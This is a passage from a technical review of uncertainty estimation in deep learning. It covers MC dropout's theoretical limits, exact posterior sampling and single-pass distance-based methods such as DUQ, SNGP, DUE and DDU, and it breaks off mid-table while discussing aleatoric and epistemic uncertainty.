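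Results on the small regression benchmarks were mixed. The learned dropout rate improved the log-likelihood from −1.48 to −0.84 on building energy use, but worsened it from −2.82 to −3.12 on concrete strength. Gal's thesis had already reported a setup in which the variational objective was best at a rate of 0.5, even though the network predicted better with no dropout. He suggested that the rate might be part of the model instead of the approximation, in which case the objective should not be used to choose it.

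Concrete dropout answers Osband's objection as he stated it, because the spread now falls with more data. The experiments did not compare the spread with that of an exact posterior, so they don't show whether it falls to the right level.

### Between two clusters of data

A model of river levels trained on readings from January and July should be less sure about April than about either of those months. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that MC dropout cannot represent this extra uncertainty in a ReLU network with one hidden layer if dropout is not applied to the inputs.

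The proof is short. The output is a weighted sum of hidden units, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\psi(a_i(x)) + b$, where $a_i(x)$ is the input to unit $i$ and $\psi$ is the ReLU function. Dropout switches the output weights off independently of one another, so their variances simply add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

Each $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant. After the ReLU and the square, it is flat on one side and rises as a parabola on the other, which makes it convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative multipliers is also convex. Between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it is therefore at most 0.1 everywhere on the line between them, however wide the gap. A better optimiser or a different prior cannot change this,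 but correlated weights could, because they would add covariance terms that may be negative.

Foong and colleagues proved a similar but looser limit for mean-field inference, the older variational method that gives each weight an independent bell curve.

Exact inference in ordinary linear regression also produces a convex variance, so convexity alone does not show that an approximation is at fault. Foong and colleagues therefore needed the exact posterior of the same network, which they sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats a setting of the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape where lower ground means higher posterior probability. It gives the ball random pushes, follows its path and records where it goes. If it runs for long enough, the recorded positions are samples from the true posterior. For a second reference, the researchers used exact inference in the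 Gaussian process that the network approaches as its hidden layer becomes infinitely wide.

They trained networks of 50 hidden units on two-dimensional inputs that fell in two separate clusters. The two references were almost indistinguishable, and both were much more uncertain in the gap between the clusters than near the data. MC dropout and mean-field inference were as confident in the gap as at the clusters.

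Adding depth removes the limit in principle, since Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, both methods can come as close as one likes to any continuous mean and any continuous variance over a bounded region. In the mean-field version of the proof, one unit in the second layer outputs the desired mean. Another outputs the desired standard deviation, which the network multiplies by a random output weight with mean zero and variance one.

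Trained networks did not use this freedom. At 300 points on the line between the clusters, Foong and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the exact Gaussian process by that of each approximation. The approximations were often overconfident by a factor of ten in the gap and somewhat underconfident at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. Foong and colleagues also started variational training from weights that already gave the right uncertainty in the gap, but training removed it, so the objective itself seems partly responsible.

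To see whether this matters on real data, they used 11,934 records from a ship's propulsion system. Each model started with five labelled records and then received 50 more, one at a time, each being the record it was most uncertain about. The numbers below are test errors (RMSE), compared with those of models given randomly chosen records.

| Hidden layers | Exact Gaussian process, own choices | Exact Gaussian process, random | MC dropout, own choices | MC dropout, random |
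|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing records by uncertainty cut the error to about a third with exact inference but tripled it with one hidden layer of MC dropout. The convexity theorem only partly explains this, because dropout did sometimes pick records from the middle of the data. Dropout also kept returning to clusters it had already sampled heavily because its uncertainty there did not fall, which is close to what Osband had described.

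The usual benchmarks had hidden the problem because they hold out a random part of each dataset for testing, so nearly every test point has training points around it. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) sorted each dataset by one input at a time and held out the middle third. Mean-field inference, which had done well on the random splits, failed catastrophically on two of the datasets. A much older technique, the linearised Laplace approximation, did well on both kinds of split. It fits one bell curve around the trained weights, keeps the correlations between them and treats the network as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. But the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of weights.

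### A thousand and twenty-four candidates

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) tested MC dropout on a regression with ten weights, for which the exact posterior has a formula. They generated the data from known weights, so the model was correct by construction. Dropout either keeps each fitted weight or sets it to zero, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ models. None matched the true weights, so the dropout posterior gave those weights zero probability. The KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite for dropout, 3.2 for mean-field inference and 0.8 for a Gaussian that allows correlations between weights.

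Any finite collection of weight settings gives the same zero, including a thousand samples from a perfect sampler, so the zero counts less against dropout than it seems to. Drawing more HMC samples fills in the shape of the posterior, but dropout's 1,024 models always sit at the corners of a box, with the fitted weights at one corner and zero at the opposite one, so ten numbers determine them all. The data can move and stretch the box, but cannot make it resemble a posterior in which the weights are correlated or one with two separate peaks.

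In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani raised a related mathematical objection to MC dropout, which Ghahramani had introduced with Gal. They argued that its variational objective is not properly defined, because the approximate posterior puts all its probability on isolated points. Gal's thesis offers a repair. A computer can store only finitely many numbers, so one can restrict the prior to those numbers, which makes the KL divergence finite without changing the training loss. The objective is then well defined, but the approximate posterior still covers only isolated points.

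### Depth in place of correlation

OATML's main defence of simple weight distributions came from Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*. They pointed out that users need the distribution over weights only to get the distribution over predictions, and that a deep network can turn independent weights into strongly related predictions. Their results cover mean-field Gaussian distributions, not dropout, so they support MC dropout only by analogy.

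The effect is easiest to see without ReLUs. Suppose a signal passes through a random weight $a$ and then splits between two others, $b_1$ and $b_2$, with all three independent. The network's overall weights are the products $ab_1$ and $ab_2$. Both contain $a$, so they vary together, with covariance $\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathbb{E}[b_1]\,\mathbb{E}[b_2]$. Farquhar and colleagues proved that in a linear network, three layers of independent weights are enough to correlate every pair of overall weights, and they extended a weaker version of this result to networks with units that never output exactly zero. They also proved that a wide enough network with two hidden layers can match essentially any continuous posterior over predictions.

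Like the depth theorem of Foong and colleagues, this result proves that good settings exist. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that it does not show that training will find them. The construction needs some weights to have almost no variance, and the training objective penalises that.

Their experiments address this gap indirectly. They ran HMC on networks of about 1,000 weights that classified points from two interlocking half-moons, and measured how much worse a bell curve approximates the posterior when it ignores correlations between weights. The difference was large for shallow networks and fell quickly as layers were added. But they started every HMC run from a mean-field solution and examined one peak of the posterior, which may have favoured regions where correlations matter little. The deepest ReLU networks also classified only 75% of test points correctly, against 99% for shallow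 ones, so their samples are less reliable.

They also compared published results on ImageNet. Methods that ignore correlations were about as accurate as methods that model some of them. They took this as a sign that correlations matter less in large networks. But in two of the three comparisons, the method that ignores correlations had about twice the calibration error, for example 0.057 versus 0.028 with a 152-layer network.

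Farquhar and colleagues responded to Foong and colleagues by noting that the one-layer theorem does not apply to deep networks, and that the mean-field limit becomes very loose when inputs have many dimensions. The dropout limit does not loosen, because convexity holds along every line in any number of dimensions. But it becomes less relevant, since a new input seldom lies between training points in high dimensions.

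The two groups' experimental results agree more closely than their conclusions do. Farquhar and colleagues also plotted a small regression with a gap in the data. In the gap, a three-layer mean-field network was more uncertain than a one-layer network but less uncertain than HMC. It was still unclear what happens in large networks, because nobody yet had a trustworthy reference to compare them against.

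### Whether the exact posterior is worth having

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to produce a reference posterior. HMC processes the whole training set at every step and can need tens of thousands of passes over the data to produce a single sample, so they spread the work over hundreds of Google's specialised chips. According to *Looking at the posterior* (2022), this let them run HMC on a 20-layer residual network, far larger than the networks in earlier comparisons.

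On test data resembling the training data, the HMC posterior gave better predictions than ordinary training or deep ensembles. Deep ensembles' predictions were closer to HMC's than mean-field inference's were, although ensembles are not designed to approximate a posterior. So depth had not closed the gap between mean-field inference and HMC at this scale.

But when Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the test images, for example with noise, the near-exact posterior did surprisingly badly, in some cases worse than a single ordinary network. They explained why in a second paper later that year. In a set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black. The weights attached to those pixels always multiply zero, so the training data don't constrain them, and they remain as random under the posterior as under the prior. When noise brightens the corners of a test image, those random weights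 affect the answer. Ordinary training happens to avoid this because weight decay shrinks unused weights to zero.

Here a more faithful approximation gave worse predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which is a serious problem for the safety argument because those are the inputs where epistemic uncertainty is supposed to help. The prior is at fault. It lets unused weights take any moderate value, so computing the posterior more accurately does not help.

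An earlier finding had also cast doubt on the exact posterior. Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found that image networks predicted better when they raised the posterior to a power $1/T$ with $T$ below 1, which they called a cold posterior. This strengthens the preference for weights that fit well. At $T = 0.5$, for example, a setting of the weights that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. If the model and prior were right, this adjustment should be unnecessary. Wenzel and colleagues judged their sampler accurate enough and suspected that the prior was wrong.

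Later work mostly points to other causes. Izmailov and colleagues found little benefit from cooling, and traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on flipped and cropped copies of each image. These copies are not independent evidence, and the formula for the posterior doesn't properly account for them. The usual likelihood for classification also allows for more label noise than a carefully cleaned image set contains, and cooling compensates for that. Cold posteriors are therefore weaker evidence against Bayesian inference than they first seemed, but the poor results on corrupted images still stand.

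A method that is faithful to the posterior may still behave badly on shifted data, but that behaviour can be tested directly. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested a range of methods on images with increasing blur, noise and other damage, and on text and advertising data. Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not predict good calibration on shifted data. Deep ensembles did best overall, ahead of MC dropout, and an ensemble of about five networks gave most of the benefit.

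A likely reason is that networks trained from different starting points reach different solutions, while dropout only produces thinned copies of one solution. An ensemble requires training and storing several networks, which dropout avoids. This comparison is more useful than any of the theorems for choosing a warning signal, though even the ensembles became less trustworthy as the images got worse.

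### The return to sampling

HMC at the scale of the 2021 study took too much computation for practical use. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that this has changed and that the field should drop variational methods in favour of sampling. The newer samplers start from networks trained in the normal way and explore around each of them in parallel. Many use small batches of data or skip the correction step that classical samplers apply. Sampling now takes about as long as the initial training, where it used to take 10 or 100 times as long.

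Their evidence includes three image networks of moderate size. The scores are log-likelihoods on test images, where higher is better.

| Network and data | Weights | Rival method | Rival's score | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Deep ensemble | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Weight averaging | −0.56 | −0.31 |

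The predicted probabilities improved more than the accuracy did. Accuracy rose from 90% to 91% on the first network and stayed at 77% on the second. On the third, calibration error fell from 0.014 to 0.005, but the comparison was with a single network made by averaging weights from late in training, which is easier to beat than an ensemble. Sommer also led the study behind the first two rows, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat those results.

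These results support sampling as a way to predict, but they are weaker evidence about exact inference. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can check whether a sampler has reached the true posterior in networks of this size, and they defend sampling as a better approximation. Their comparison of the three networks also leaves out shifted images, on which the near-exact posterior of 2021 had done worst.

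The main computational burden has meanwhile moved from training to prediction. Every stored sample is a complete network that has to process each new input, and Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a prediction can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as one from an ordinary network. They propose compressing the samples into a smaller set after training, and regard this as one of the main problems still to solve.

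## Estimating uncertainty in a single pass from distances between features

Ensembles, dropout and posterior sampling all need several networks or several random passes for each prediction, which may take too long in a car. From 2020, OATML researchers looked for a measure of uncertainty that one network could produce in one pass. They based it on the network's features, the vectors it computes just before its final layer. If a new input's features lie far from those of every training example, the network was probably not trained on anything like it. Unlike MC dropout, this approach does not attempt to approximate a posterior over all the network's weights.

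Researchers sought an alternative to deep ensembles for speed, but also because ensembles can be overconfident far from their training data. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) trained a deep ensemble to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. Its members all learned nearly the same diagonal boundary, so they agreed almost everywhere, and the ensemble did not signal uncertainty even far from the data.

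### Distance to class centres

The method in that paper, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), gives each class $c$ a centre $e_c$ in feature space. For an input $x$ with features $f(x)$, the score for class $c$ is

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $W_c$ is a learned matrix, $n$ is the number of coordinates in the centre and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The score is 1 at the centre and approaches 0 far away. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and a low highest score means high uncertainty. Softmax probabilities have to add up to 1, so some dog breed always gets a fair share of a cat photograph. DUQ's scores have no such constraint, and the cat can score near zero for every breed.

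Training pulls each example's features towards the centre of its own class and away from the centres of other classes. Each centre is a running average of the features of the examples in its class.

### Feature collapse

This training does not control which features the network gives to unfamiliar inputs. A classifier may discard information that does not help separate its classes, so an unfamiliar input can end up with the same features as a familiar one. Van Amersfoort and colleagues called this feature collapse. When it happens, no measure of distance in feature space can detect the unfamiliar input.

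They illustrated the problem with two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both usually within a few units of zero, where the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. The best classifier ignores $x_2$. Suppose an input has $x_2 = 1{,}000$. If $x_2$ is a medical measurement, the system should raise an alarm, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the system should ignore it. The labels don't show which case applies, so someone has to build in an assumption about which differences matter.

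The usual assumption is a two-sided Lipschitz condition, also called bi-Lipschitz. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

with $L_1$ above zero. The lower bound keeps the features sensitive: inputs that differ must get different features, which rules out collapse. The upper bound keeps them smooth, so that a trivial change to an image cannot throw its features across the space. Without smoothness, the network would generalise poorly, and distances between features would mean little.

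DUQ encourages both with a gradient penalty, $\lambda\big(\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x) \rVert^2 - 1\big)^2$, which grows when the summed scores change too quickly or too slowly as the input changes. Van Amersfoort and colleagues said they could not fully explain why the penalty works. At each input, it constrains change in only one direction, so the features could still collapse in the others.

The penalty nevertheless made a large difference in the main test, which trained on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN, the set of house-number photographs, as unfamiliar data. It raised DUQ's AUROC (given as a percentage from here on, so 50 is guessing) from 86.1 to 92.7. Without the penalty, DUQ did worse than a plain softmax network, which scored 90.6. A five-member ensemble scored 93.3. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%, as one would expect if it forces the network to keep irrelevant information.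 On a simpler test with pictures of clothing as familiar data and handwritten digits as unfamiliar, DUQ scored 95.5 and the ensemble 86.1, but DUQ had already reached 94.8 without the penalty.

DUQ took only 25% longer per prediction than a softmax network, but training it was about as slow as training the whole ensemble, because the penalty requires differentiating a gradient. Training was also unreliable. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes failed attempts to train DUQ on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, attributes the failures to the gradient penalty, and reports that replacing the penalty eventually fixed them.

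### A Gaussian process as the output layer

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues at Google (2020), starts from a worst-case argument. If the labels of unfamiliar inputs are chosen to make predictions score as badly as possible, the best strategy under common scoring rules is to use the classifier's predictions on familiar inputs and give every class equal probability on the rest. To follow this strategy, a model needs a measure of how far an input is from the training data. An ordinary classifier's confidence instead reflects the input's distance from the boundary between classes, which can be large even when the input resembles nothing in the training set.

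Their method, SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process), replaces a neural network's final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance grows as features move away from those of the training data. It also uses spectral normalisation to limit how much the earlier layers can distort distances. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector, and after each training step the program scales down every matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen limit.

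This supplies the upper bound, but the lower bound also needs residual connections, in which a block of layers adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input instead of replacing it. If $g$ changes at most $\alpha$ times as fast as $x$, with $\alpha$ below 1, the correction cannot cancel a difference between two inputs. Each block multiplies distances by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. The guarantee is loose in deep networks. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, a distance could shrink about a thousandfold or grow 58-fold.

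Engineers often give up even that guarantee. The OATML methods that adopted spectral normalisation set the limit at 3, which allows $\alpha$ above 1. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) partly defends this by proving that, under mild assumptions, residual networks roughly preserve distances between the coarse, low-frequency parts of images. Its experiments suggest that this still holds at limits above 1.

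Liu and colleagues also tested spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process separately. They scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, another ranking measure on which 1 is perfect. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 and shown house numbers, the plain network scored 0.882, spectral normalisation alone 0.879, the Gaussian process alone 0.876 and the two together 0.923. Neither change helped without the other, which fits the theory, but for networks trained on CIFAR-10, each change alone produced most of the gain. SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per image, against 3.9 for the plain network and 38 for a ten-member ensemble.

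OATML's next method, Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), also puts a Gaussian process on top of a network, but approximates it differently. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) criticises SNGP for representing the process with a fixed number of random features, which makes it a linear model. With enough data, such a model's uncertainty shrinks everywhere, even where there is no data. On a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the training data, SNGP's error band was wide in the gap after 1,000 training points, but after a million it was as narrow there as around the data. DUE instead summarises the training set with a few learned pseudo-examples, called inducing points, and its band stayed wide. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and training took only 3% longer than for a softmax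 network.

The paper also found a cause of feature collapse in deep kernel learning, which trains a network and a Gaussian process together. The training objective contains the log determinant of the covariance matrix between training examples, which falls as their features become more similar. Training can therefore improve the objective by squashing the feature space. One such model without the Lipschitz constraint separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 49.8, no better than guessing, while a model with the constraint scored 95.9. But the unconstrained model also used a different architecture, without residual connections, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spectral normalisation.

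DUE scored 95.8, compared with 94.0 for both SNGP and DUQ and 96.7 for a five-member ensemble. Unlike DUQ, it can also predict numerical values. One test used about 750 records from an infant health programme. The task was to estimate how much each child would benefit from treatment and to refer 10% of cases to an expert. Choosing those cases by DUE's uncertainty left an error of 0.48 on the rest, compared with 0.91 when choosing them at random. For an ensemble, choosing by uncertainty instead of at random reduced the error from 1.14 to 0.76. This test is closer to the intended use than distinguishing objects from house numbers, though no expert took part.

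### Fitting a density after training

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the special output layers were necessary at all. Their method, DDU, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation.
2. Run the training set through it once more and record the features. For each class $c$, compute the share of examples $\pi_c$, the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$. This fits one Gaussian, or bell curve, per class.
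3. For a new input with features $z$, compute the density $q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$. Low density means high epistemic uncertainty, and the system should not trust the prediction.
4. If the density is high, read the entropy of the softmax output as aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose the features have a single dimension and two equally common classes have centres at 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A correct softmax layer would then give these values:

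| Feature $z$ | Density | Softmax probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | over 99.9% for one class | 0.003 | Familiar and clear |
| 2 | 0.054 | 50/50 | 0.69 | Familiar but ambiguous |
| 12 | 0.0000000000000025 | over 99.9% for one class | almost 0 | Unfamiliar |

Judged by entropy alone, the unfamiliar input would be among the clearest cases. DUQ, by contrast, can give an ambiguous input a score similar to that of an unfamiliar one, because the ambiguous input lies between two class centres, fairly far from both.

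Mukhoti and colleagues argued that density can measure epistemic uncertainty because it responds to new data as the definition requires. Adding an unfamiliar example to the training set raises the density around it, so the uncertainty there falls. They also proved that a single network's entropy is not a reliable measure of epistemic uncertainty. If an ensemble has similar predictive entropy on two inputs but disagrees more on one of them, at least one member must have lower entropy on that input than on the other. Nobody knows in advance whether the network they trained is that member.

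The main results are averages over 25 runs of a 28-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of the ImageNet collection.

| Method | Passes | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDU | 1 | 96.0% | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Five-member ensemble, predictive entropy | 5 | 96.6% | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
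| Five-member ensemble, mutual information | 5 | 96.6% | 97.2 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Plain softmax entropy | 1 | 96.0% | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| SNGP | 1 | 96.0% | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| DUQ | 1 | 94.6% | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |

DDU matched the ensemble with about a fifth of the compute and was no less accurate than a plain network. On images of house numbers, the two older single-pass methods did no better than plain softmax. Liu and colleagues had found SNGP ahead of an ensemble on the same pair of datasets, but they used a different uncertainty score and ranking measure, so the order of these methods depends partly on who runs the test and how.

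Every method scored far lower on a harder test. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and used ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen to fool standard classifiers, as the unfamiliar data. With a 50-layer network, DDU scored highest at 59.4, followed by ensemble disagreement at 55.5 and softmax entropy at 50.7. A detector with DDU's score would still miss many unfamiliar images or raise frequent false alarms.

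Standard image sets contain few ambiguous pictures, so they barely test whether a method can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore built Dirty-MNIST. They used a generative network to blend pairs of handwritten digits into images with several plausible labels, then mixed these in equal numbers with ordinary digits. Pictures of clothing served as unfamiliar data. Softmax entropy was low for clear digits and high for ambiguous ones, but ranged from low to high for clothing. Density was much lower for clothing than for either kind of digit, but did not distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones, so the method needs both measures. When the researchers trained on more of Dirty-MNIST, density rose while entropy stayed about the same. The separation failed in two older architectures without residual connections, where the densities of clothing and digits overlapped.

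### Gradual shift

In these tests, inputs either resemble the training data or come from another dataset altogether. But a camera in fading light produces images that gradually drift from the training data, so a useful test would show when the predictions become wrong. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) measured how well each method's uncertainty separates wrong predictions from right ones as conditions worsen. They called this calibration, although it tests how predictions are ranked by uncertainty, not whether stated probabilities match how often the predictions are correct.

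The tests used CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset with the same corruptions, and scenes from a driving simulator in which the sun set and rain grew heavier. For the street scenes and the simulator, the networks labelled every pixel. The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones.

| Method | Damaged CIFAR-10 | Damaged street scenes | Driving simulator |
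|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 85.0 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| MC dropout | 86.6 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| Plain softmax entropy | 78.2 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| DUQ | 77.3 | did not converge | did not converge |
| DDU | 67.3 | 73.1 | 46.7 |

DDU came last on every test, and in the simulator its density was slightly worse than guessing. Mukhoti and colleagues had also tested DDU on damaged CIFAR-10 images, where it beat the other single-pass methods, but their task was to tell damaged images from clean ones. A slight blur makes a truck look unusual and lowers its density, even if the network still labels it correctly.

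DDU can be partly defended against this criticism. It uses density to screen out unfamiliar inputs and softmax entropy to judge the rest, whereas Postels and colleagues evaluated the density alone. They also had to adapt DDU to label pixels, making simplifying assumptions that may have hurt its performance. Still, the two-step procedure needs a threshold between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and there is no natural place to set one when the shift is gradual.

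SNGP did better, which Postels and colleagues attributed to the fact that it takes uncertainty from the prediction itself. A later account of SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), recommends treating distance to the training data and distance to the decision boundary as equally important. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2024) combined the two distances by rescaling DDU's density to between 0 and 1 and multiplying the class scores by it. If two classes have raw scores of 4 and 0, a density factor of 1 gives the leading class 98%, a factor of 0.25 gives it 73%, and a factor of 0 gives it 50%. Confidence therefore falls smoothly as an input becomes less familiar, without a threshold.

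### What the distance constraint contributes

An ablation by Mukhoti and colleagues suggests that removing the Lipschitz constraint does not do serious damage, even though the constraint is supposed to make feature distances meaningful. On house numbers, their 28-layer network scored 94.4 with softmax entropy, 96.1 with density but no spectral normalisation, and 97.9 with both. On CIFAR-100, a harder test, the corresponding scores were 89.4, 90.9 and 91.3, so density alone brought most of the gain. In a network without residual connections, spectral normalisation changed the density scores by less than half a point, and density scored lower than an ensemble of the same architecture. Mukhoti and colleagues noted that residual connections already make a network sensitive to its input.

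Postels and colleagues found no clear tendency for stronger regularisation to improve uncertainty estimates in DUQ, SNGP or DDU. They suspected that straight-line distance between images, which the regularisation relies on, means little when images have thousands of pixels. But they ran this test on a small fully connected network, and such networks ordinarily lack the residual connections that the lower bound requires.

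Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) ran a more direct test in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, using DUE and a density-based method called NatPN. The two-sided constraint reduced feature collapse, mostly through the residual connections. It improved detection on digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or microscope images of tissue. It also made the networks less accurate on shifted data. For example, forcing a digit classifier to keep information about colour made it less accurate when the colours changed. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had anticipated this conflict with their irrelevant variable.

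In *Density-Softmax* (2023), by contrast, removing a Lipschitz constraint reduced accuracy on heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images from 91.2% to 78.6% and worsened calibration. That constraint limits how fast features can change, which plausibly helps against blur. The result is weaker evidence about the lower bound, which is supposed to prevent collapse.

Better features appear to matter more than the constraint. When Charpentier and colleagues pretrained a 50-layer network on ImageNet before training it on CIFAR-100, DUE's detection score rose from 80.0 to 90.2 and NatPN's from 85.8 to 89.1. These gains should be treated with some caution because STL10, one of the five datasets they used as unfamiliar data, takes its images from ImageNet. Pretraining on a large collection makes it harder to say which inputs are unfamiliar to the network.

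This has encouraged researchers to add uncertainty estimates to pretrained networks. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) found little difference with and without spectral normalisation in an 18-layer residual network, and used this to justify working with ordinary pretrained networks. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a way to check whether a given network is suitable. It assesses feature collapse in networks trained without spectral normalisation by measuring neural collapse, the tight bunching of each class's features that often occurs late in training.

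In the most controlled recent ablation, *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) trained one small architecture on five CIFAR-10 classes and froze its features. Adding spectral normalisation and a residual connection raised the AUROC of ensemble disagreement on images of house numbers from 54.4 to 62.8, but a separate score computed without labels still ranked these images as more familiar than the training classes. The paper concludes that the quality of the features governs the label-free score.

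DDU is still used as a baseline, and the software library *probly* (2026) includes both DDU and DUQ. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) recommends such methods where response time is critical, but warns that, unlike an ensemble, they cannot represent several distinct explanations of the same data. Some of the newest work on pretrained models still uses distance but does not fit a density. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) attaches a small Bayesian output module to a pretrained vision transformer and applies spectral normalisation only to that module, which enforces the upper bound there. It assumes that pretraining has already kept different inputs apart, as the lower bound requires.

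## Whether disagreement between models measures what data could teach them

OATML researchers have measured epistemic uncertainty in at least three ways: the variance across dropout passes, the mutual information, and the density of training features around an input. All three are supposed to reflect what a model could still learn from data, but they need not agree. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argued that Gal's thesis and his paper with Kendall had helped cause confusion by using the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several quantities each. OATML lists the paper among its own publications, and Bickford Smith had published with Gal on active learning in 2023.

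### Two labels for many quantities

Let $p_n$ be a model's prediction after $n$ training examples and $p_\infty$ the prediction it would reach with unlimited data. If epistemic uncertainty is the part of the model's uncertainty that more data can remove, it should equal the long-run fall in entropy, $H[p_n] - H[p_\infty]$. Aleatoric uncertainty is then the remaining entropy, $H[p_\infty]$.

Bickford Smith and colleagues found that researchers confuse $H[p_\infty]$ with the randomness of the process that produced the training data, the randomness of the test data, and the average member entropy. A model's final prediction need not match any real process. If the data lie exactly on a curve but the model can only fit straight lines, it will treat the misfit as noise however much data it gets. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* likewise calls the split "a modeling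 convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data".

When discussing epistemic uncertainty, researchers confuse the long-run fall in uncertainty with the mutual information and with uncertainty about the model's weights. Weights can be uncertain without affecting ordinary predictions, such as those attached to the corner pixels of digit images, which are always black.

The critics dispute Kendall and Gal's claims that aleatoric uncertainty stays roughly constant as training data grow and does not rise on unfamiliar inputs. The first claim would hold for $H[p_\infty]$, but Kendall and Gal measured the network's current estimate of the noise, which can change with every new example. In their street-scene test, this estimate averaged 0.106 with a quarter of the training data, 0.156 with half and 0.111 with all of it, and it more than doubled on indoor photographs. Bickford Smith and colleagues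 also think some plots in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* give a misleading impression of how uncertainty changes with more data.

They also reject the association between a model's uncertainty and its accuracy. Kendall and Gal had shown that accuracy rose as they discarded the most uncertain pixels, so the association held on their test images. The objection is that nothing guarantees it elsewhere, because a model computes its uncertainty from its own beliefs, which may be wrong.

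### A coin of unknown bias

The mutual information and the long-run fall in entropy both start from the current predictive entropy. The mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the models that are plausible now, while the long-run fall subtracts the entropy the model will end up with.

Suppose a model has to predict the next toss of a coin and starts with a uniform belief about the chance of heads, $\theta$, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each value of $\theta$ plays the part of one sampled network. The averaged prediction is 50/50, with a predictive entropy of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The average entropy is

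$$\int_0^1 \big[-\theta\log\theta - (1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)\big]\,d\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which leaves a mutual information of 0.19 nats. After enough tosses the model will know $\theta$, so the uncertainty that data can remove depends on the coin:

| True chance of heads | Entropy after unlimited tosses | Uncertainty removed |
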